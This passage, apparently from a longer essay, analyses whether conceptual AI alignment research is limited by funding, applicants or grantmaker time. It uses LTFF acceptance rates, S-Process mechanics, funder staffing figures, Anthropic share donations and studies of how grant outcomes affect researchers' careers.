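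The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants by name, so readers can find conceptual work among them. Longterm Wiki's copy of its grant table includes $79,000 in 2025 for a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts all 89 organisations the fund recommended that year, but by broad causes such as AI and biology. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from many public sources. Lists like these can show how much money conceptual work receives, but they leave out applicants who were refused.

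| Funder and period | What the rate is a share of | Rate | Can conceptual work be separated out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | All applications | 37.4% | Among public grants only |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 applications | 19.3% | Among public grants only |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $150 million requested | 3–7% (expected) | Not from these totals |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 applications | 6.4% | Not from these totals |
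| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 applications | Below 7.5% | Among grants only |

The LTFF has the highest acceptance rates in the table, but in 2023 it was turning away projects it wanted to fund, so these rates can't be used to rank the funders by how short of money they are.

### Why applications are a poor count of researchers

The formula above counts each application as a different person, but many people apply to several funders. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors fund projects together, describes applicants who approach dozens of funders one at a time. Suppose ten researchers each apply to five funds, and each gets one grant. The funds' overall acceptance rate is 20%, with ten grants from 50 applications, even though every researcher has funding. Adding up the 40 rejections would wrongly suggest that many people are unfunded.

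The first Lightcone Commons round in 2026 complicates the count further, because dividing its grants by its applications would not give an acceptance rate in the usual sense. The platform had imported live applications from the LTFF and two other sources, so some applicants entered without applying to it directly. Evaluators could also recommend groups that had never applied anywhere, and an application that arrives too late for one round goes into the next. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of the platform, set a deadline of 22 August, promised recommendations by 22 October, and estimated that funders would give out $15–25 million. Lightcone Commons has since settled the round's grants.

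The acceptance rate also depends on when a funder starts counting applications. In rounds run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an application normally needed a small early grant, called a speculation grant, before evaluators considered it on the same terms as the others. Evaluators can now let in applications without one. A rate based on the applications that reached evaluators would be higher than one based on all submissions, just as the LTFF's rate is higher when it excludes desk rejections.

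Training programmes raise a different problem because they offer a fixed number of places. If ten mentors take two people each and 400 apply, the programme admits 5% whether 20 of the applicants are good enough or 200. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts by theme the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by four programmes, including MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers. This can show where the field is training its next researchers. To learn whether able people are missing out on conceptual research, we would need to know how many rejected applicants the mentors in that area would have taken with more places.

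The applicant pool also depends on what funders have already said. People who heeded Open Philanthropy's warning about research on agency didn't apply to do conceptual work, so Open Philanthropy could have accepted a high share of the conceptual proposals in its 2025 call and still missed most of the people who might do that work.

### Good projects that had to wait

The best evidence about the LTFF comes from grants that its managers wanted to make but could not. In mid-2023, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its current bar, which were for projects its managers had already judged good enough. In the formula's terms, the fund had found that $Q$ was larger than $G$, which an acceptance rate cannot show.

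Its bank balance supports this. The fund had spent about $1 million a month that spring and had $993,000 in reserve on 3 July, enough for one more month. It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year and expected to make several of the grants it had on hold once it raised some money. Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and Zhang and colleagues report that donors gave enough to claim the full match.

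A manager who joined the LTFF in January 2022 had earlier told readers that the fund was much shorter of excellent applications than of money. Within about a year and a half, it was holding back grants it had already judged worth making, which supports the view that the limit depends heavily on the year. This change does not show how many of the held grants were for conceptual work. When a reader asked for a breakdown by cause, a manager replied that the fund did not have a good one. Conceptual research would in any case be only a small part of one cause.

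Some applicants didn't know their grants were on hold. One had applied at the end of April and heard nothing for months, despite sending two emails. A manager apologised and said an explanation was coming. Such an applicant might take another job, and the fund's records would then list them as having withdrawn.

Borderline applications show what a fund would do with a little more money. The Long-Term Future Fund published disguised versions of nine grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. They ranged from $6,000 to $175,000 and totaled $566,000. Four were for studying AI systems, two for AI governance, two for biological security and one for building a community of AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia. The fund said donations would let it pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

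Most of the people in these examples have records that an outsider could check, such as papers in major machine learning venues or advice to government agencies. So an applicant could have a strong record and still be on the edge of what the fund could afford. None of the nine projects is in agent foundations. The nearest is a $65,000 experiment to test whether language models pursue goals. This may be because conceptual applicants were rare, because the fund found them easy to accept or reject, or because nine examples are too few to include one. A reader regretted that the fund didn't say which of the nine it had funded.

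A fund's managers may disagree about which projects are above the bar. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The manager who investigated the grant strongly favoured it, but two others who studied it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar. The managers voted to fund it. The fund tends to approve a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral, on the theory that this finds more of the rare big successes.

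How a fund combines its managers' scores can change how many good applicants it appears to have. Suppose three managers score a proposal 9, 5 and 5, and the bar for funding is 7. A fund that averages the scores gets 6.3 and rejects the proposal, while a fund that goes by the highest score accepts it. Opinions about conceptual research vary a great deal, so two funds with the same managers and applicants could report quite different shortages of good applicants if they combined scores differently.

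The bar can also differ by topic for reasons unrelated to quality. The LTFF became stricter about one kind of interpretability research, partly because the subject had attracted money and jobs elsewhere. Applicants in that area would have found it harder to get a grant even if they were as good as the previous year's applicants.

Acceptance rates also count a partly funded project the same as a fully funded one. The LTFF was considering a year's stipend for a researcher in biological security, who then found money elsewhere for most of the year. The fund paid the difference, $17,000. This was a good result for the researcher, but someone who needs $100,000 and gets $17,000 from the fund and nothing from anyone else is seriously short of money, and the rate doesn't show it. The amounts requested, granted and received from other funders would distinguish the two cases.

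Asking for less money can sometimes get a project funded. One reader of the nine examples asked whether those applicants would have succeeded if they had asked for 10–25% less. A fund that requires 10 units of value per $100,000 would reject a $100,000 project worth 9.5 units. If the researcher can do the same work for $90,000, the project's value rises to 10.6 units per $100,000 and the fund should pay for it. But if the researcher can't finish the proof with the smaller grant, the fund saves $10,000 and probably loses most of the 9.5 units.

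### How the S-Process values the next dollar

Some funders already collect most of the information needed for the test at the margin. The S-Process is a method for combining several evaluators' judgements and several donors' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants have used it, and Lightcone Commons runs on a newer version. Each evaluator estimates how useful each additional amount of money would be to a project, rather than just approving or rejecting it. This estimate is called a marginal value function.

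Suppose an evaluator gives these values to successive payments of $50,000 (again, the numbers are invented):

| Project | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research group | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Independent mathematician | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Workshop | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With $200,000, the evaluator would make the payments worth 10, 8, 7 and 5 units, or 30 units in total. The next $50,000 would go to the workshop and add 4 units. If the bar is 3 units per $50,000, the evaluator is short of money, because another $100,000 could go to payments that meet the bar. With $400,000 and the same three projects, the evaluator would make all six payments worth at least 3 units and have $100,000 left, and so would be short of researchers.

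The table also shows how much another applicant would add. If someone who needs $50,000 and whose work is worth 8 units joins the $200,000 round, the evaluator would fund that person instead of the workshop, which adds 3 units. An extra $50,000 would add 4, so money is slightly scarcer than people here. The acceptance rate wouldn't help with this comparison, because all three projects get some funding and the rate is therefore 100%.

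When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Say one donor has $2 million and would give the mathematician up to $60,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $90,000. They split the first $60,000 two to one, so the first donor pays $40,000 and the second pays $20,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $30,000 alone. According to Lightcone Commons, without this arrangement donors to nonprofits prefer to wait for somebody else to pay. A project that several people like can then get no money, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a rejection on merit.

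Donors can rank evaluators the way they rank projects. *Lightcone Commons* explains that a donor can follow one evaluator's recommendations until they seem only as good as a second evaluator's, and then start funding both. This could matter for conceptual research, because a donor who trusts a mathematician's judgement doesn't have to persuade the other evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Nate Soares, who helped write *Corrigibility*, among the twelve evaluators of its 2025 round, so at least one of them had proved theorems in the field.

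These values are still the evaluators' opinions. If an evaluator doubts agent foundations as a whole, their S-Process values will make the field look as though it has plenty of money and no good projects. One evaluator's 5 may also be another's 8. The most informative comparisons are between projects rated by the same evaluator, or between two evaluators who know the same conceptual work and disagree about it.

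Some of this could become public. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that evaluators may publish their funding order, including the project's name and how much of the recommended amount it received. If an evaluator who knows agent foundations recommended $600,000 for five projects there and they received $250,000, the $350,000 shortfall would be direct evidence that work the evaluator considered good lacked money. But donors may have withheld it because they had none left or because they didn't trust the evaluator. To tell which, we would also need to know whether they spent the money on other projects they valued more highly.

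### Figures that would settle the question

Funders could publish a small table on conceptual work once a year. Here are four imaginary funders that each fund six of the 30 conceptual proposals they receive. All four have a 20% acceptance rate, but each has a different problem.

| | Short of money | Short of researchers | Doubts the agenda | Short of time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the bar | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
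| Rejected because of the applicant or plan | 14 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Rejected because of the agenda | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Never fully examined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Funded | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Money left for such work | None | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

The funder that is short of money should also publish how much the eight good proposals it turned down would have cost, and how far above the bar they were. If they cost $700,000 in total and were well above it, a donor would know roughly what a gift would achieve. The funder with $800,000 left could most usefully add a description of the best proposals it rejected, disguised like the LTFF's nine, so that other experts could say whether they agree with the rejections.

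Funders would have to count applicants as well as proposals, and record how many rejected applicants got the money elsewhere. They would also need to use the same definition of conceptual work for grants and rejections. Otherwise a funder could count a theorem about neural networks as conceptual work among its grants but not among its rejections.

Privacy is a difficulty in a field with a few dozen full-time researchers. If only one rejected proposal were about shutdown, a reader could probably guess who had submitted it. The LTFF reported for 2023–24 that 25 of the 141 people and groups it paid had asked for anonymity, and another 13 had asked it to leave them out of its public reports. Funders could address this by combining several years of data, or by giving their records to one outside person who would publish only the joint totals. That person could also match applicants across funders,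 which no funder can do from its own records.

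## Whether the shortage is of people to judge grants

In the formula for acceptance rates, the number of grants was the smaller of $G$, the number a fund can afford, and $Q$, the number of applications above its bar. Staff time adds another limit, $J$, the number of good applications that grantmakers can find, examine and approve in a year:

$$\text{grants} = \min(G, Q, J).$$

Suppose a fund has 12 good applicants and enough money for 12 grants, but its staff can evaluate only 7 of the applicants. Neither another $100,000 nor a thirteenth good applicant would lead to more grants, but another grantmaker could add up to five. To an outsider, the fund seems unable to find good people, because it turns applicants away with money left over.

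### Money and staff in 2026

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser argued that AI safety as a whole was short of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give away tens of billions of dollars within several years, but depended on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. Coefficient Giving was advising many of these donors while also handling about $1 billion from Good Ventures for 2026. He estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually be delayed by another year.

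His team had also closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting founders. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) identifies this as the call for AI governance projects, so it wasn't the 2025 technical call that mentioned research on agency.

Julian Hazell, who had just left the foundation after two and a half years, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide, in full-time equivalents, investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His experience at work is better evidence. He regularly saw proposals that might well have cleared the bar rejected or left waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. But Hazell worked on governance and policy, and he doesn't say whether the same happened to proposals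 from mathematicians.

Some funders save time by limiting who can apply. The research organisation FAR.AI, which had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give out, says in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by experts, "due to limited evaluation capacity". An unknown theorist would first have to persuade one of those experts to nominate them.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures and best guesses, covers eleven funders. Six of them give an idea of the scale:

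| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | No figure | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million | 8 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million | 1 |
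| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No figure | No figure | 1 |

The eleven funders gave roughly $550 million in total in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, although these totals count some money twice because one funder passes it to another. They have 109 staff in total, well above Hazell's range, probably because the bulletin includes people who don't investigate grants.

Coefficient Giving has since found ways to spend faster. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Investigations are shorter, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.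 Grants have also become larger, and most of the foundation's catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from 2026.

The foundation still says that staff time is its main constraint. This is compatible with the very large total for August, because a grantmaker with a fixed number of hours can give away more money by making larger grants, although that doesn't help a researcher who wants $100,000.

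### The Anthropic share listing

Much of the money that funders expect is still in shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling a record $81.3 billion of stock at $83 a share. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of Anthropic's staff have joined a scheme in which the company matches donated shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at about $95 a share, staff had pledged $23 billion, which would bring in roughly another $53 billion from the company.

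Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own charitable fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, or $112 billion at the listing price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. If AI safety got 1% of the staff donations and matching shares, it would receive $760 million, more than the bulletin's eleven funders gave in 2025. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will give through donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity with no deadline for paying it out.

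The sums also change daily. TechCrunch valued the company's fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares at a combined $156 billion on the first day of trading. Four days later, Canelakes valued them at $144 billion, using a closing price of $87.64.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. The couple also held a stake in Anthropic and moved it into a nonprofit in 2025. If AI shares lost half their value, gifts from staff, founders and the company would all shrink together, much as several AI safety funders ran short at once after FTX collapsed. A funder that had hired enough people to judge grants in expectation of those gifts could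 then have too little money to give out.

### How a grantmaker creates a grant

In its active grantmaking, Muehlhauser's team recruits a founder to fill a gap and helps them start quickly. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened this process to the public with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations.

The Tailwind team published a list of initiatives it would like to see, but also accepts other ideas. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, the team looks for founders by approaching people directly, sending out talent scouts, holding pitch days with partner organisations and paying a bounty for successful referrals. It filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. It invites promising candidates to send a proposal about their record, abilities and plans, and meets the best of them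 for a short pitch.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million usually pays for 9 to 18 months of planning, testing the idea and building a team. If that goes well, the founder can ask for $2–20 million to launch the organisation, sometimes after only three months, and later for $20–200 million or more. Grantmakers often help with recruitment too. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* mentions one who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

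All this takes much more staff time per dollar than judging proposals, because most of the work comes before there is anything to fund, and some searches find nobody. These invented figures include the hours spent on failed attempts:

| Grant | Amount | Staff hours | Money moved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a large organisation | $10 million | 40 | $250,000 |
| Proposal from a new organisation | $1 million | 80 | $12,500 |
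| Organisation whose founder the funder recruits | $5 million | 800 | $6,250 |
| One year's stipend for a theorist | $100,000 | 80 | $1,250 |

Recruiting a founder can still be the best use of those hours if the organisation would not otherwise exist. Funding the stipend moves the least money per hour, because the funder has nearly as much to check as it would for a $1 million grant. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that legal risk and running costs also rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. So a short-staffed foundation has a reason to pass over small conceptual grants even when it thinks they are good value for money.

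Tailwind does little to change this. Its smallest standard grant is twice that stipend, and the team wants founders who can build and manage a growing organisation. A few theorists with a capable director might fit, but someone working alone probably wouldn't.

The foundation calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" on the Tailwind site, while in its September update it says the limit is staff time. Muehlhauser connects the two claims by writing that available founders are another limit, but that grantmakers can find more of them by spending longer on the search. He adds that much of the team's success has come from people outside its networks. So the foundation mostly lacks people to recruit founders, and it needs them because too few founders come forward by themselves.

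### Why many readers were not convinced

A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied to Muehlhauser by naming five established organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. The commenter asked why these organisations weren't already fully funded if the only shortage was of grantmakers. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had supported almost all of them, most within the past year.

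Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money. It might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on one foundation. The extra work it wants to do might be useful, but not useful enough for the foundation to fund. The foundation might have funded it recently and not had time to check whether its needs had grown. Or the group might still be waiting for its first review. More staff at the foundation would help only in the last two cases.

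The same commenter pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time recommenders, who look into applications for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this works, a much larger foundation should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser answered that his foundation already supported many of the fund's grantees, that he knew discouraging facts about some others, and that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which part-time recommenders don't do.

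His answer explains why the foundation wants full-time staff, but it doesn't rule out using part-timers for the other work. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving published about three grants in 2025 for each of its current staff, compared with eleven at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund made 234 grants with a staff of one because it gives budgets to outside "regrantors", who make their own decisions. These grants are much smaller and may be worse, but people evidently had time to make them.

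Another commenter extrapolated from McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 people in AI safety, so if there are 50 grantmakers, each one serves 28 people. With about ten people in an average organisation, that is fewer than three grants per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them. The commenter objected that almost anyone might count by that standard. A third reader thought AI safety had few grantmakers for its size compared with fields such as space technology, where judging a 75-page application takes specialist knowledge.

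Readers also complained about the job advertisement. Although the foundation had said it had too few applicants, its rejection message, which a reader later posted, mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser had explained that hiring rounds often end with too few candidates above the bar, and that hiring below it would use up managers' time. Readers asked why he didn't hire more managers, or accept slightly weaker grantmakers rather than leave millions of dollars unspent. His foundation was describing its job applicants as funders describe researchers, and here too the number of applications is poor evidence of how many people could do the work.

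One reader thought the whole argument depended on whether active grantmaking succeeds, and had seen no evidence strong enough to justify confidence that it does. The published evidence is mostly anecdotes from grantmakers. For example, 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that Hazell suggested a policy institute start a fellowship and arranged a grant for it. The institute had already considered the idea, so the suggestion may only have made the fellowship start sooner. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

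The most extreme reply is *from a grants economy to a gifts economy*, which argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers couldn't place the coming money, because the field lacks the talent and ideas to use it. The essay proposes giving people money as gifts, with less evaluation, to find talent funders don't yet know about.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, also doubted that the field mainly needs more hours of evaluation. When he and the other managers closed the fund in 2026, he wrote that he saw more value in helping the AI safety community notice and act on important considerations that others underrate. He was speaking for himself, and other managers may disagree.

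The LTFF had relied on part-time fund managers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Parikh thought full-time grantmaking left too little room to develop deep views. But part-time managers are slow, and small grants need a lot of steady work. Many of the grants that excited him most, such as payments to individuals or companies, were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, and over time this affected what he was willing to consider. He and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable.

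Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. It planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money under the old managers' oversight, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to use the rest to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and starts with about $1 million. Its grants will usually be under $150,000, and it will accept applications from individuals all year and aim to reply quickly. Its managers think the field is short of organisations. They say there are many courses and fellowships to find and train people but much less help for anyone starting something new, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. They also hope to fund projects that nobody would have thought to ask for.

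Theorists could benefit from this, since technical safety is one of the fund's main areas and the grants are the right size. But $1 million pays for only about ten people for a year across all the fund's areas. A quick reply is also useful only if the reviewer can tell whether the mathematics matters.

### Why conceptual work is costly to judge

If one grantmaker can serve 28 people, two could serve everyone who does conceptual alignment research full time. Coefficient Giving has 70 staff working on AI safety and could easily spare two. The difficulty is finding two people who understand the work well enough.

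If a proposal studies agents that accept a shutdown command, any good mathematician can check that the theorem follows from the assumptions. The grantmaker can't ask for an experiment to settle whether those assumptions describe a machine that anybody might build, so it needs a referee who knows which similar definitions have already failed and why. Only a few dozen people do such work full time, so many possible referees will have worked with the applicant, be competing for the same money or favour a rival approach. 80,000 Hours warns that experts often disagree and that grantmakers then have to decide whom to trust. For a conceptual proposal, that decision may take as much study as judging the work directly.

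The job also tends to put off people who could do this. Hazell says it suits those who prefer breadth, and advises anyone who wants to spend six months on a single research question to look elsewhere. Parikh prefers part-time judges for a similar reason.

The wait for results also makes it hard to identify good grantmakers. Suppose a grantmaker funds five conceptual projects a year, and it takes five years to learn whether each one succeeded. After ten years, 25 projects have results. If one in ten of an average grantmaker's projects succeeds, they would expect two or three successes, and a grantmaker who is twice as good would expect five. But the average grantmaker has about a 10% chance of getting five or more by luck, and the better one has about a 10% chance of getting two or fewer. So even after a decade, a funder could easily mistake one for the other. If results took only a year,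 the same grantmaker would have 45 of them after ten years, and the first would arrive after one year.

A long delay in getting a grant may also make other funders suspicious of a project, because somebody else has probably seen it and said no. 80,000 Hours says part of a grantmaker's job is to find out whether earlier funders had good reasons for saying no. If an earlier funder rejected a proposal because they couldn't understand it, the next one may count the rejection as evidence against the applicant.

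Funders can judge large numbers of theory proposals when universities already teach the subject. AISI assessed all of the more than 800 submissions to the British government's Alignment Project, helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and then used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose among the full proposals. The winners include projects in mathematics and learning theory, subjects that thousands of academics can referee. Agent foundations has far fewer qualified referees, so a funder that copied this method would still have to find people able to review the proposals.

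### How freely to fund newcomers

One poster on the forum LessWrong wrote that thousands of talented young safety researchers had decent ideas but couldn't prove it to a grantmaker, and proposed that funders simply pay them. The poster said their friends had been sharper at 18, when none of them could get a grant, than at 25, when they had a chance.

A researcher who had benefited from such grants disagreed, calling this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler doesn't know which machine pays best and learns only by playing, so money spent on one machine can't be used to test another. The researcher said grantmakers had already paid newcomers to retrain or continue their research, and had seen no field-changing results. Because success was always unlikely, the researcher considered this only slight evidence against paying newcomers, but still a reason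 to set a higher bar for grants. The researcher added that the number of opportunists had grown.

Another participant thought funders had never properly tried it, and wanted them to commit to newcomers for at least two years and ask for less output. Funders would select people by how their thinking developed over a year of occasional mentoring, and would value a good criticism as highly as a new idea. Above all, experienced alignment researchers would decide whom to fund, instead of grantmakers. Each established researcher might receive five tokens, each of which would fund one person for two years with no questions asked.

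At $100,000 a year, giving five tokens to each of 20 researchers would cost $20 million, about 2% of what Muehlhauser expected from Good Ventures in 2026. The tokens would pay for 100 newcomers, more than the number of people who now do conceptual research full time, and the funder would have to judge only the 20 researchers. But if those 20 shared a blind spot, most of the newcomers they chose would share it too.

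The two critics of the original post also disagreed about how to recognise promise. The researcher who wanted a higher bar had wasted a long time looking for new ideas before understanding why older ones failed, and thought newcomers should first learn past work in agent foundations. The advocate of tokens replied that most people who study that work miss its deeper lessons, and that it matters more whether someone keeps asking why a question is worth answering and what would follow from an answer. That habit is hard to see in a written application, and an experienced researcher might need months of conversation to notice it.

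## How past funding and career prospects change the number of researchers

The number of strong applicants a funder sees depends partly on earlier grants. Critics of the funders say that the grants and jobs on offer determine what career a young researcher can expect, which affects what topic they choose and whether they can spend the years it takes to become good at it. Those who do become good at it make up the funder's later applicant pool. On this account, ten years of thin funding for conceptual alignment research will leave few people to fund afterward.

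Past funding can fail to add researchers at any of these steps. Grants change what people expect only if they hear about them and believe they will continue, and a one-year stipend with no job after it gives people little reason to expect a career. Expectations change the choice of topic only for people who are undecided, not for someone who would study agency unpaid or someone who would never leave number theory. Practice takes years, so the income has to last for years too. One commenter calls technical alignment one of the few important fields in which students can't quite take a degree, and says they are torn between learning what gets them a job and studying alignment in their spare time. Finally, skilled people have to apply, and the funder has to recognise their skill.

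If $M$ people could do the work, the number who eventually apply is

$$A = M \times h \times c \times s \times a,$$

where $h$ is the share who hear of the field, $c$ the share of those who choose it, $s$ the share who stay through the years of practice, and $a$ the share who then apply. Here is an invented example in which better career prospects change only two of the shares:

| | Poor prospects | Better prospects |
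|---|---|---|
| Able people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hear of the field | 20% | 20% |
| Choose it | 10% | 15% |
| Stay through the years of practice | 50% | 70% |
| Apply | 60% | 60% |
| Applicants | 6 | About 13 |

Neither change is very large, but together they double the pool. A problem at a single step can also undo the gains from the others. If a funder warns people not to apply, as Open Philanthropy came close to doing for research on agency, good prospects at the other steps won't help that funder much.

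Nobody has measured these shares for alignment, but economists and sociologists have studied several of the links in ordinary science, where there are enough researchers to compare.

### Who applies again after a rejection

A Dutch programme gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000 and uses a strict cut-off in the review scores. The applicants just above and just below it are nearly identical, so which of them wins is close to chance. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared what happened to them afterwards. (A Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to lead to later success.)

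| | Just above the cut-off | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won one | 26% | 10% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, researchers who narrowly won a first grant collected about €180,000 more than those who narrowly missed one, not counting the first grant. Reviewers account for some of this gap, since winners who applied again succeeded more often. But if the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. The losers had stopped applying, mostly without leaving academia or moving abroad.

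The first grant had no measurable effect on how much the winners published or how often others cited them. So if a funder later saw stronger interest from past winners, part of the reason would be that a lucky win had encouraged them.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* describes a replication led by Vincent Traag, which pooled 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Near the funding cut-off, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant, a gap that could be due to chance. Traag's team also modelled all applicants, not just those near the cut-off, and estimated that someone of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a win and a 29% chance after a loss. Winning did not reliably improve later review scores, so the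 difference in later success came mainly from who applied again.

Rejection can also drive people out. Three other researchers followed 1,184 junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's grant system over the next ten years. The near-miss scientists who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, and over the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

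The NIH study proposes that the rejected scientists who stayed may have learned from failure. Traag's team suspects selection, because rejected scientists are more likely to apply again if their work is going well. Either way, the rejections made the field smaller. There is little sign that they removed the weakest people, since the rejected scientists who stayed had looked no different before the decision from the winners who stayed.

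These studies support the last step of the critics' argument, though the effect ranges from large in the Netherlands to slight elsewhere. It could be larger in conceptual alignment research, because an independent researcher whose grant isn't renewed may have no income, while a biologist who misses a grant usually still has a university post.

### How much money it takes to change a topic

The NIH also sets aside money for topics it wants more scientists to study, and calls for applications on them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. He compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier abstracts, then looked at who applied.

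Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a "qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The advocacy group ACSH, summarising a working-paper version, illustrates such a move with a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and methods. It also gives $1 million, but describes this as an increase of about 65%, so the proportional figure is uncertain. The published abstract says only that the amount is substantial.

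The dollar figure is of little use for estimating what theorists would need, since they have no animals or laboratory staff to replace. But a mathematician who moves into agent foundations still has to learn a new literature and give up some standing in the old field. If mathematicians behave like the NIH's scientists, they will mostly apply for funding on topics close to their own. The Alignment Project asked for work on computational complexity theory, which many academics already do. Fewer people work on topics close to agency, so a call for research on it would need either more money or applicants who have not yet settled on a topic. Students are the obvious group, but the NIH data provide little evidence about them.

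ACSH reports that the targeted grants raised the number of publications by 16–24%, but that many scientists went back to their main interests when the money ended. A funder who wants a larger applicant pool in ten years would therefore have to keep paying. However, Myers finds that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than repay the extra cost.

Longer grants may not be enough without secure jobs. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a national sample of academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, while both longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. These are survey answers, not observed behaviour, but they fit the situation of someone on a stipend. A researcher whose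 income stops in two years needs something to show by then, and a failed attempt at a hard theorem would do little to support the next application.

### When extra money goes into pay

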